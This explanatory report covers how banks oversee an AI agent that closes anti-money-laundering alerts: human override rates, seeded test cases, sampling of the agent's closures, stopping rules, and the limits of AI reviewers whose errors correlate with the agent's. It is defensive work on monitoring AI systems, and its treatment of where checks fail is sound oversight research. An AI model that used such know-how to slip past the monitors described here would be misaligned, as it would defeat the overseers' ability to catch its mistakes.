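| Reviewer's role | Level 1, business accounts |
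| Versions | Agent 3.2, closure policy 7, screen layout 4 |
| Later outcome | Level 2 recommended a report on day 12; reporting officer filed it on day 18 |

Based on the two codes, the bank can give the agent access to the commercial database and stop it from treating text that a customer typed as confirmation of a purchase. The later outcome supports the investigator's decision but doesn't prove that the florist laundered money.

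### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Let e be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, d the chance that an investigator overrides a wrong one, and f the chance that she overrides a right one. The override rate is then

ed + (1 − e)f.

Suppose investigators never override a correct recommendation, so f is zero, and the override rate is 2%. The agent may be wrong 2% of the time, with investigators catching every mistake. Or it may be wrong 10% of the time, with investigators catching only a fifth of its mistakes. In the second case, 8% of all recommendations are wrong but not overridden.

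Even a small f can account for most overrides. Among the invented bank's 7,000 proposed closures, investigators who catch 30% of the 14 mistakes make about four correct overrides. If they also override 2% of the correct proposals, they add about 140 unnecessary ones. If they caught twice as many mistakes, monthly overrides would rise only from about 144 to 148, too small a change for a manager to notice.

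Clerks at Polish job centres rarely overrode the software that sorted unemployed people into groups, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they rejected its result in just under 1 in 100 cases. The most common reason was a lack of time to consider decisions in detail, but clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

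The override rate can even fall as the agent gets worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If investigators behave that way, d is smaller than f, and the override rate, which equals f + e(d − f), falls as e rises.

### Measuring with seeded cases

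A bank can estimate d and f directly with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers placed in an investigator's normal queue. To estimate d, it might take an old alert that ended in a report, change the names and dates, and attach a recommendation to close. The most realistic source is an alert that the agent got wrong, with its original write-up. To estimate f, the bank seeds alerts that it has thoroughly investigated and found innocent, with a correct recommendation to close.

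Suppose the invented bank seeds 100 wrong closures and 200 right ones over three months. Investigators override 40 of the wrong ones and four of the right ones, so the estimates are 40% for d and 2% for f. The 95% confidence intervals are about 30% to 50% for d and about 0.5% to 5% for f. At five minutes each, the 300 tests take 25 hours of investigators' time.

That estimate shows that the bank's reviewers miss about half of the seeded mistakes or more, but it is too imprecise for calculating the agent's error rate, e, from the formula. With an override rate of 2.1% on ordinary alerts, the best estimate of e is about 0.3%, but if f were 0.5%, e would be about 4%. The bank therefore has to measure e by re-examining the agent's decisions.

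Seeded cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In this example they add about 33 wrong closures a month to the 14 that occur naturally, so investigators see mistakes more than three times as often as usual and may become more alert. They may also recognise a test, for instance because the customer has no recent card payments, and warn their colleagues. The bank can seed only mistakes it has found or imagined, so the tests won't show whether investigators would catch other kinds.

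The results measure a team's performance more reliably than an individual's. If 20 investigators split the 100 wrong closures equally, each gets five. An investigator who catches 40% of mistakes would miss all five about 8% of the time, so one or two people of average ability would probably look incapable by chance.

Staff should know that the bank uses seeded cases, but not which alerts are seeded. Software must withdraw each seeded case before anyone files a report, restricts an account or contacts a customer because of it. The bank can then show the investigator the answer, so the test also serves as training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using cases where the AI is known to be wrong to train the people who oversee it.

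### Do overrides improve decisions?

A bank should want more overrides only if they are usually right. No published study seems to have measured how often financial-crime investigators are right when they override a system. The best evidence comes from courts, probation offices and child protection, where professionals see a risk score and may override it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released, and judges often overrode its recommendation. The researchers could observe this misconduct only among released defendants. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved by using differences between strict and lenient judges, since cases were assigned to judges roughly at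 random. They then compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cautions that only 62 judges took part.

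The better judges had no more experience than the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

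In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers, who overrode the risk level in 10.6% of cases. They used the AUC to measure how well risk levels predicted rearrest. The AUC is the chance that a person who was arrested again had a higher risk level than one who wasn't, counting ties as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the people whose levels officers changed, the AUC fell from 0.67 before the override to 0.56 after it.

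More than half of these overrides applied a general policy, most often that people convicted of sex offences should get stricter supervision. Those sex-offence overrides cut the AUC from 0.66 to 0.51, while overrides made at officers' own discretion cut it only from 0.67 to 0.63. If the two types had not been recorded separately, the researchers would have blamed officers' judgement for a loss of predictive accuracy that came mainly from the policy. The AUC is a slightly unfair test of the policy, because the outcome was an arrest for any offence and the policy may have been aimed mainly at new sex offences.

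Discretionary overrides required a written justification and a supervisor's approval, but neither requirement prevented the decline. The reason officers gave most often was substance abuse, which was already a factor in the score. An investigator makes the same mistake if she escalates an alert because the money went to a high-risk country when the agent has already counted that country against the customer.

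Call screeners at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined their decisions when a fault produced wrong risk scores for some calls, creating something like an unintentional seeded test. A high enough score triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which screeners could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. They sent 66% of all calls with that label for investigation, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, more than half of the underscored group needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

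The fault often made the software read a family's records as zero, much as an agent may treat a failed search as a clean result. Screeners could still open the original records and hear the caller, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that all this helped screeners catch the wrong scores. The researchers count a score as wrong when it differs from the one the model should have shown, so their study doesn't establish whether screeners can catch the mistakes of a model that is working as designed.

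Reviews of the wider research are mostly discouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive evidence that college students did better because advisers used their discretion. But it also cites a Kentucky study in which judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A bank should check whether its investigators override closures more often for some nationalities than for others.

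Investigators may do better than the judges did, because they assess what a customer has already done, while bail judges and probation officers have to predict what someone will do. Investigators can also sometimes find a document that settles the question. The studies suggest that good overrides may come from information the model lacked, since both the screeners and the best judges seem to have used such information. A bank can test this with the evidence field by comparing later outcomes for overrides that cite a record the agent didn't have with outcomes for overrides that only reweigh what it did have.

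### What supervisors have said

In SR 11-7, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve told banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track their outcomes. They wrote that if the override rate is high, or if overrides consistently improve on the model, "it is often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". Consistent improvement is the better test, because a high rate alone may mean that reviewers are overriding a good model badly, as most of the bail judges did.

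The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, omits that passage and does not contain the word "override". The regulators still say that user feedback can improve a model, that banks should compare outputs with real outcomes, and that a model which no longer performs as expected may need adjustment or redevelopment. A bank could justify an override record on those grounds, although the guidance is voluntary and excludes AI agents.

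Rules for other kinds of model are firmer. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), in the version that applied in Britain in January 2024, requires banks to document overrides of their own credit ratings and who was responsible for them. Banks must also analyse how the loans with overridden ratings performed, including separately for each person responsible. *Input and Output Overrides*, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), requires institutions to limit the frequency and size of overrides, and to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override often and materially. A limit makes sense for a credit model whose users want to approve more loans, but it would be dangerous for alert investigations, because an investigator who had reached it would have to approve closures she believed were wrong.

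### Incentives

Productivity targets can limit how many overrides staff make. If a bank expects 12 alerts an hour and an override takes 15 minutes to investigate and write up, each override takes the time allotted to three alerts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore advises that overriding should not harm the careers of staff who work under a throughput target. The bank can leave the time spent on overrides out of the target and keep the override form short.

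Fear of blame has a similar effect. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with judges feeling safer because they would share the blame for a mistake with the algorithm. Investigators can share the blame in the same way when they close an alert on the agent's advice, but not when they close one that the agent recommended escalating. A bank should therefore expect too few overrides of escalation recommendations, and it can encourage them by promising not to punish a closure that was reasonable on the evidence.

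Override counts are a poor way to rate investigators, who could raise their count by escalating harmless alerts or lower it by approving everything, depending on which managers reward. The count wouldn't identify the best people anyway, since Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates. But their paper cites a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires, so an unusual count may be a reason to look closer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well, because a high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. The invented bank could have a senior investigator judge a few of each person's overrides and agreements without knowing what the agent had recommended.

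## How sampling finds wrongly closed alerts

An override record covers only alerts that a person reviewed. When the agent wrongly closes an alert by itself, nobody is likely to complain, because the launderer has no reason to and the victims usually don't know which bank handled their money. Under tiered automation or agent-led decision, a bank therefore has to look for these misses by having people re-examine a sample of the agent's closures.

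Overall accuracy hardly changes when misses increase, because suspicious alerts are rare. If the invented bank's agent wrongly closed 70 of the month's 200 reportable alerts instead of 14, it would still be right on about 99% of its 7,000 closures, but it would miss 35% of the reportable alerts.

*The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* suggests that banks measure recall (the share of suspicious activity caught) separately from precision. The invented bank's agent passes 186 of the 200 reportable alerts to people, so its recall is 93%. But the Wolfsberg definition counts only known suspicious activity, so a bank that never re-examines closed alerts would know of no misses and calculate its recall as 100%.

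The bank also has to define a miss before counting them. The Wolfsberg Group expects that better monitoring systems may ignore some activity that older ones treated as suspicious, so a reviewer applying the old standard would count closures that the bank no longer considers mistakes. The invented bank counts a closure as a miss if the facts a competent investigator could have found at the time justified a report.

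### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the bank picks 300 of the 7,000 closures at random and its reviewers find nothing wrong. If a share p of closures are misses, the chance that one random closure is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

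*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer. For 300 sampled closures the bound is 0.99%, so the bank can't rule out about 70 misses in a month when 200 alerts warrant a report.

| Closures checked, no misses found | 95% upper bound | Misses that bound allows in 7,000 | Chance of this result if there are 14 misses |
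|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 70 | 54% |
| 600 | 0.50% | 35 | 28% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 14 | 3% |

The calculation for the last column starts with one wrongly closed alert. The chance that a sample of 300 leaves it out is 6,700 in 7,000, or 95.7%. The chance that the sample leaves out all 14 is about 0.957^14, or 54%. If the agent wrongly closes 14 alerts every month, the bank would therefore find none of them in more than half of its monthly samples.

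Finding no misses in a sample of 1,500 would lower the upper bound to about 0.2%, but the bank is unlikely to get that result if its true miss rate is 0.2%. It should expect to find three misses, which would put the upper bound at about 0.5%, or 36 misses. At five minutes each, 1,500 checks take 125 hours, compared with 25 hours for 300. The bank could instead combine five monthly samples of 300, provided that the agent, closure policy and mix of alerts stay the same.

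For the month the bank sampled, the calculation assumes only that the bank chose the closures at random and that reviewers recognise every miss. It holds even if the misses are related, for instance because they all involve one criminal gang. To apply the result to next month, the bank must also assume that the agent and the alerts will be much the same. The formula slightly overstates the bounds because it allows the same closure to be drawn twice. The exact limits are 68 misses for the sample of 300 and 12 for the sample of 1,500.

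The assumption about reviewers is the weaker of the two. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises that when a study detects no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. In the earlier test with seeded cases, the invented bank's investigators caught 40% of wrong closures. If its sample reviewers do no better, the bank must divide the bound by 0.4. The bound from the clean sample of 300 then rises to about 2.5%, or 174 misses, and the chance of finding none of the 14 rises from 54% to 78%. Reviewers therefore need enough time to search the records from scratch.

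### Sampling by risk, alert type and version

With a simple random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on closures that are almost certainly sound. In stratified sampling, the bank divides the closures into groups and draws a random sample from each, with a larger share from the groups where it expects more misses. In an earlier example, the riskiest fifth of the invented bank's closures contained ten of the 14 monthly misses. Over three months, a stratified sample might produce these results:

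| Group | Closures | Checked | Misses found | Closures each check represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 4,200 | 1,400 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| The rest | 16,800 | 1,400 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 21,000 | 2,800 | 11 | – | 42 |

A simple random sample of 2,800 closures would probably find five or six misses, about half the 11 found in the stratified sample. But the bank has to weight the stratified results to estimate the miss rate. The 11 misses are 0.39% of the closures checked, nearly twice the true rate, because reviewers checked a third of the riskiest closures and only a twelfth of the others. Multiplying each miss by the number of closures it represents gives 42 misses in 21,000, or 0.2%. However, reviewers found only one miss in the larger, lower-risk group, and a second would have raised the estimated total from 42 to 54.

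A bank should also sample each alert type separately, because a general sample can include too few alerts of a less common type. If 350 of the 7,000 closures concern trade payments, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 were closed correctly, the upper bound on the share of wrongly closed trade-payment alerts is 18%.

Each new version of the model needs its own sample, because months of clean results from the old version may be little evidence that the new one closes alerts correctly. The bank could check more closures in the first weeks after an update and fewer once results accumulate. The FFIEC similarly tells examiners to consider earlier findings, weaknesses in a bank's monitoring and recent mergers when they choose a sample's size and content.

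Reviewers can also pick closures because something about them looks wrong. They might examine alerts that the agent closed after searches that returned nothing, or earlier closures for customers who later came under police inquiry. Targeted samples are often the quickest way to find mistakes, but reviewers can't estimate a miss rate by weighting them, because nobody knows how likely each closure was to be selected.

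The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners, illustrates the problem using an example of 100 commercial loans. Examiners choose 24, including all four from the two riskiest categories, and find that the bank has misclassified five. They may report five errors in 24 loans, but they may not conclude that about 21% of the 100 loans are misclassified, because the errors include all four of the riskiest loans and only one of the other 20 in the sample.

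### Blind double review

One reviewer's opinion is a weak standard for judging the agent, especially when misses are rare. If reviewers wrongly object to 2% of sound closures, they will raise about six false objections in a sample of 300, which on average contains only 0.6 real misses. A bank can measure how reliable its reviewers are by giving the same alerts to two people without showing either one the agent's recommendation or the other's answer. It should mix in some alerts that ended in reports, so that reviewers can't assume the agent closed them all.

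Suppose each of two reviewers objects to six closures out of 300, but they agree on only two of these. They give the same answer for 292 closures, or 97%, which sounds reassuring. Two people who each picked six closures at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is about 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With so few objections, kappa can vary a lot between samples, so the bank should also report the counts. Both reviewers questioned only two of the ten closures that at least one of them questioned.

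Double review also gives a rough estimate of the misses that both people overlooked. Suppose that over a year one reviewer finds 12 confirmed misses, the other finds ten, and eight appear on both lists. The first reviewer found eight of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If her 12 are 80% of the total, there were about 15 misses. Together the reviewers found 14, so they both overlooked about one. This estimate assumes that they overlook misses independently, so it is probably too low if both tend to accept the same false invoices.

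When reviewers disagree, a senior investigator should read both sets of reasons without knowing who wrote them and get any record that would settle the question. The bank should keep the original answers, because answers changed after discussion would make the reviewers look more consistent than they were. If the disagreement comes from an unclear policy, the policy's owner has to clarify it. Meanwhile, any alert that one reviewer finds suspicious should go to Level 2 immediately, since the reporting period may already have started.

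Reviewing everything twice doubles the work. The bank could instead do a second review of every closure the first reviewer questioned and a random tenth of those the reviewer accepted. It can't skip the accepted closures entirely, because they include any wrongly closed alerts that the first reviewer missed.

### The tests that U.S. Bank stopped

Sampling closed alerts can't reveal activity that never raised an alert. To find it, banks use below-threshold testing, in which investigators examine a sample of activity just outside the alert limits. If much of it is suspicious, the limits exclude too much. U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest US bank, ran such tests for about five years.

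In February 2018, federal prosecutors charged its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, with failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and failing to file a SAR. They agreed to defer prosecution for two years. The company accepted that the account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* was true.

The bank's monitoring software scored transactions every month. The bank set a fixed number of alerts for the software to produce, rather than investigating everything above a certain level of risk, and cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also used 22 separate rules and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and it acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers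 (possibly including duplicates) triggered alerts for wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

By October 2009, staff had tested 47 items that fell less than 10% outside the limits, and 17 led to a SAR. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer reported this to the chief compliance officer as 26%, although 17 of 47 is 36%. He warned that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should investigate more alerts. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that SAR rates over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the overall average at 50%. A small sample was enough to find such a common problem, but the invented bank needs hundreds of checks to find a miss rate of 0.2%.

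Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to lower the thresholds but did not have enough investigators. In about April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. This claim was based on a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed it, and did not account for the delay before review. The U.S. Department of Justice said the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding reportable activity that it did not have the resources to address.

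The limits were hard to remove. A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts, and in February 2013 the bank replaced it with score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. An automated closure rule could hide a staffing limit in the same way if managers chose its probability cut-off to give investigators a convenient number of alerts.

The bank later re-examined six months of transactions to find activity it had missed because of its alert limits and other gaps, including unmonitored money transfers by non-customers. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 SARs covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late SARs to the suppression of alerts. About 9% of the additional alerts led to a SAR, far less than in the below-threshold tests. Those tests had covered only four rules and the activity closest to the limits, so they could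 show that those limits were too strict but not how much the bank was missing overall.

They also could not detect every kind of suppression. Another of the bank's policies stopped the rules from raising a new alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier alert, even if the earlier one had led to a SAR. FinCEN reports that a review of three rules in 2013 found about 6,888 "productive" alerts that this policy had suppressed. A bank therefore needs to list everything that stops an alert from reaching an investigator and sample what each item excludes. At the invented bank, that means testing activity just below the monitoring limits and closures with a probability just below the 0.33% threshold for human review.

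U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank paid FinCEN another $70 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer.

Neither the bank's technical checks nor its staffing decisions were independent. The employee who managed the monitoring software prepared its "validation" himself, then asked a colleague to acknowledge reviewing it, assuring him that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The people who run an AI agent should not choose the sample, judge the results or be able to cancel the tests.

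### When to stop automatic closure

U.S. Bank had the results it needed, but its managers could choose to ignore them. A bank can make this harder by deciding in advance what each result will trigger and by reserving the staff to carry it out. The invented bank can base its rules on how often a good agent and a bad one would produce each result in a random sample of 300, if reviewers recognise every miss:

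| Misses found in 300 | Chance if 14 of 7,000 closures are misses | Chance if 70 are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 5% |
| One | 34% | 15% |
| Two | 10% | 23% |
| Three or more | 2% | 58% |

If the bank stops automatic closures whenever it finds three misses, it will stop the better agent in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. It will stop the worse agent in the first month 58% of the time. If two misses are enough, it will catch the worse agent 81% of the time but stop the better one in about 12% of months. A bank that has spare investigators can afford the stricter rule. The invented bank uses two misses as a reason to look further and three as a reason to stop:

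| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| One confirmed miss | Find the cause within five working days and re-examine closures that share it |
| Two in a monthly sample | Check another 300 closures of the alert types and model version concerned |
| Three in a monthly sample | Return the affected alert types to human decision and reopen past closures |
| One miss from a fault that could affect many alerts | Same as for three |
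| Monthly sample unfinished, or reviewers catch less than half of seeded misses | Repeat the sample with other reviewers; stop automatic closures if the next one also fails |

A fault such as treating failed searches as clean results needs its own row because a single example can show that other closures are unsafe. The OCC tells examiners to look for causes that several errors share. Examiners may stop a sample early if the bank's management confirms a faulty practice. When customers or the bank face significant harm, examiners should consider whether the bank needs to review earlier decisions.

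The review of past closures should go back to the day the fault began, which may be when a new version or data source went live. If that was four months ago, the invented bank has 28,000 closures to reconsider. It can run the corrected agent on all of them, have people investigate every alert whose recommendation changes, and check a random sample of the rest in case the correction missed something.

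Before the agent resumes, the bank has to test it on fresh alerts. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the bank needs 299 checks with no misses, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. It should choose one of these tests in advance. If it starts with 299 checks and moves to the next sample size after each failed test, an agent with a 1% miss rate has about an 11% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

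### AI reviewers

A second AI system could check all 7,000 closures for much less than human review would cost. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the agent, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on the main dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent.

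If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second will repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes. With independent errors it would repeat only 8%. Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges to which n judges are equivalent as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models the result is about 1.4. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since their errors were about as closely correlated as those of models from one company. Mixing leading models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the mixed group was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

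Other research also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Adding a different type of AI may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of AI judge, and combining the two types brought only small gains.

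None of these studies involved money laundering, so their percentages won't apply to a bank. Shared errors are probably still a problem there, since a reviewer model may accept the same false invoice as the agent. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they mark shared mistakes as correct. A bank that relied on an AI reviewer to estimate its agent's miss rate could therefore greatly underestimate it.

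An AI reviewer may also judge alerts poorly. In synthetic money-laundering tests by Torres and colleagues, a language model without retrieved evidence found only 60% of suspicious alerts, and 69% of the alerts it escalated were innocent. A reviewer that sees only the alert and the agent's summary would also lack that evidence. It would do better if it ran its own searches, preferably on sources the agent didn't use. McKinsey estimates that quality-assurance agents could make up 30 to 50% of an agent network, so before paying for them, a bank should check that they find wrongly closed alerts.

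The bank can still use an AI reviewer to choose closures for people to check. Suppose the reviewer flags 700 of the 7,000 closures, and those contain eight of the 14 misses. At five minutes each, investigators could check all 700 in about 58 hours, and they would find eight misses if they recognised every one. A random sample of 700 would contain 1.4 misses on average. The other six misses are among the 6,300 closures the reviewer did not flag, so people still have to check a random sample of those and weight the results as they would for any other group.

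## How feedback improves or distorts the model

A bank can reopen a wrongly closed alert, but the model will repeat the mistake unless someone changes the model. To change it, or to check that a change worked, the bank needs labels, which are recorded answers such as "suspicious" or "innocent". Every closure, override and filed report produces a label, so banks have plenty. But if a bank trains the model on all of them without sorting them first, the model may learn the investigators' mistakes.

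### What each label measures

This ranking runs from the most to the least trustworthy evidence that an alert deserved a report:

| Label | What it measures | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fraud | A victim's loss | Days to weeks | No use for laundering; some victims never notice |
| Blind second review | Another investigator's view of the same facts | Days to weeks | Exists only for sampled alerts |
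| Law-enforcement response | The authorities' interest in the customer | Months to years, if ever | Silence doesn't clear anyone |
| SAR filed | The bank's suspicion | Usually within 30 to 60 days of detection | Doesn't prove a crime |
| Override | One investigator's disagreement with the AI | Minutes to hours | Often wrong |
| Account closed | The bank's appetite for risk | Weeks to months | Banks also close accounts for commercial reasons |
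| Investigator closure | One person's failure to find grounds for suspicion | Minutes | May only repeat the AI's recommendation |

According to the Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, there is "no gold standard for labels". Labels don't necessarily become more accurate as a case moves from an internal escalation to a SAR and then to the loss of the account. Second reviews can also be unreliable, because reviewers often check sampled cases by a shortened process, for instance without contacting the customer. An "innocent" label from a sample may therefore be less reliable than one from a full investigation.

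A filed SAR doesn't prove a crime, because the law requires only suspicion. The bank seldom learns what happened next. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a simulator for money-laundering research, states that even when a report leads to a conviction, the bank rarely finds out promptly, if at all.

Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, defend using SARs as labels. They trained their model to predict reports because a bank's task is to report suspicious transactions, while courts decide who is guilty. This is a reasonable choice, but such a model also learns the bank's habits. If investigators report most restaurants that deposit a lot of cash and overlook consultancies with no staff, the model will flag the restaurants and miss the consultancies.

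The labels that arrive first tend to be the least reliable. In online retail, *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes manual-review decisions that return within minutes or hours, while chargebacks (payments reversed after a cardholder's complaint) often come late. A bank should therefore store each label separately with its date, so that a better label can replace a provisional one. For the florist's alert, the override came first, then the Level 2 recommendation and the SAR, and a police request might follow next year.

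### Alerts that never get a label

Once an alert is closed, usually no one investigates further to find out whether the decision was right. This leads to what researchers call the selective-labels problem, where outcomes are known only for the cases that someone chose to examine. The study of bail judges had this problem with detained defendants, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive in decisions that screen people in or out. Leitão and colleagues point out that an online retailer has the same problem, because it can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it accepts the purchase.

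At a bank, the problem can begin with the first retraining. The Dutch white paper describes a model that learns from rule-based alerts people have already reviewed, then automatically closes new alerts with low scores. The first version learns from every kind of alert, but once it goes live, people see only the alerts it doesn't close. If the invented bank retrains after a year on that year's reviewed alerts, it will use the 36,000 that people saw and none of the 84,000 that the agent closed.

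Suppose that in 1,000 of the 7,000 monthly closures, as in the florist's alert, the customer typed an invoice number into a payment, and that eight of the 14 misses are among them. Such closures are wrong 0.8% of the time, four times the average. But the reviewed alerts contain no examples of this mistake, so retraining can't correct it, and the bank misses another eight each month.

The bank could instead label all 7,000 closures innocent, which would be correct 99.8% of the time. Jullum and colleagues tested something similar with data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, from 2014 to 2016. They used reported transactions, alerts that the bank had examined but not reported, and random transactions that nobody had investigated, which they treated as legitimate. They then left out one group at a time, keeping the size of the training set the same:

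| Training data | AUC on all test transactions | AUC on alerts only | Share to check to find 95% of reported transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Without unreported alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Without uninvestigated transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

A bank that tested only on alerts would have noticed almost no harm from leaving out the uninvestigated transactions (0.822 against 0.819). But on the full test set, leaving them out would have raised the share of transactions investigators had to check from 31.5% to 45.2%. The test set contained only 147 reported transactions, so the last column is less certain than the others.

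This result supports training on more than the reviewed alerts, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is safe for closures. The uninvestigated transactions at DNB had never raised an alert, so few were likely to be suspicious. At the invented bank, the shortcut would add eight suspicious invoice payments labelled innocent to the model's training data each month. A test built on the same labels would then count closing them as correct.

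### Weighting a random sample

The remedy is to label a random sample of the closures and make each one count for all the closures it represents. If the bank investigates 300 of 7,000, each has a 4.3% chance of selection, and its weight is the inverse of that chance:

7,000 / 300 = 23.3.

The 3,000 alerts that people review anyway keep a weight of 1. The weights of the reviewed alerts and sampled closures add up to 10,000, so the weighted training data roughly matches the mix of alerts that the bank receives. The training program multiplies the penalty for each wrong prediction by the alert's weight, so an error on a sampled closure counts 23 times as much as an error on a reviewed alert.

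Selecting cases at random matters more than how they are weighted afterwards. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to recover a single answer from selectively labelled data. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to its true outcome. Every kind of case must also have some chance of getting a label. An investigator who picks closed alerts to review because of a rumour from the branch breaks the first assumption. An agent that closes everything below a cut-off breaks the second, because those alerts never get labels and weighting the others can't make up for that. A random sample satisfies both assumptions if the bank finishes the investigations it starts.

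De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They propose using the consistency of experts to fill in missing labels. If the invented bank's investigators would always close a certain kind of alert, the bank could label other alerts of that kind innocent without reviewing them. This saves review work, but investigators can be consistently wrong. If they all accept typed invoice numbers, their mistake enters the training data as a correct label.

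Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. As calculated earlier, a sample of 300 often contains none of the 14 misses, and the bank then estimates zero. When the sample contains one miss, the estimate is 23, and when it contains two, it is 47. The average over many months is right, but a monthly estimate has a standard deviation of about 18, which is larger than the 14 misses being estimated. Over a year, the bank would estimate 168 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 61.

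A common approximation gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For the invented bank this is 10,000² / 166,333, or about 600. The month's 3,300 labels therefore estimate an average over all alerts about as precisely as 600 labels drawn at random would.

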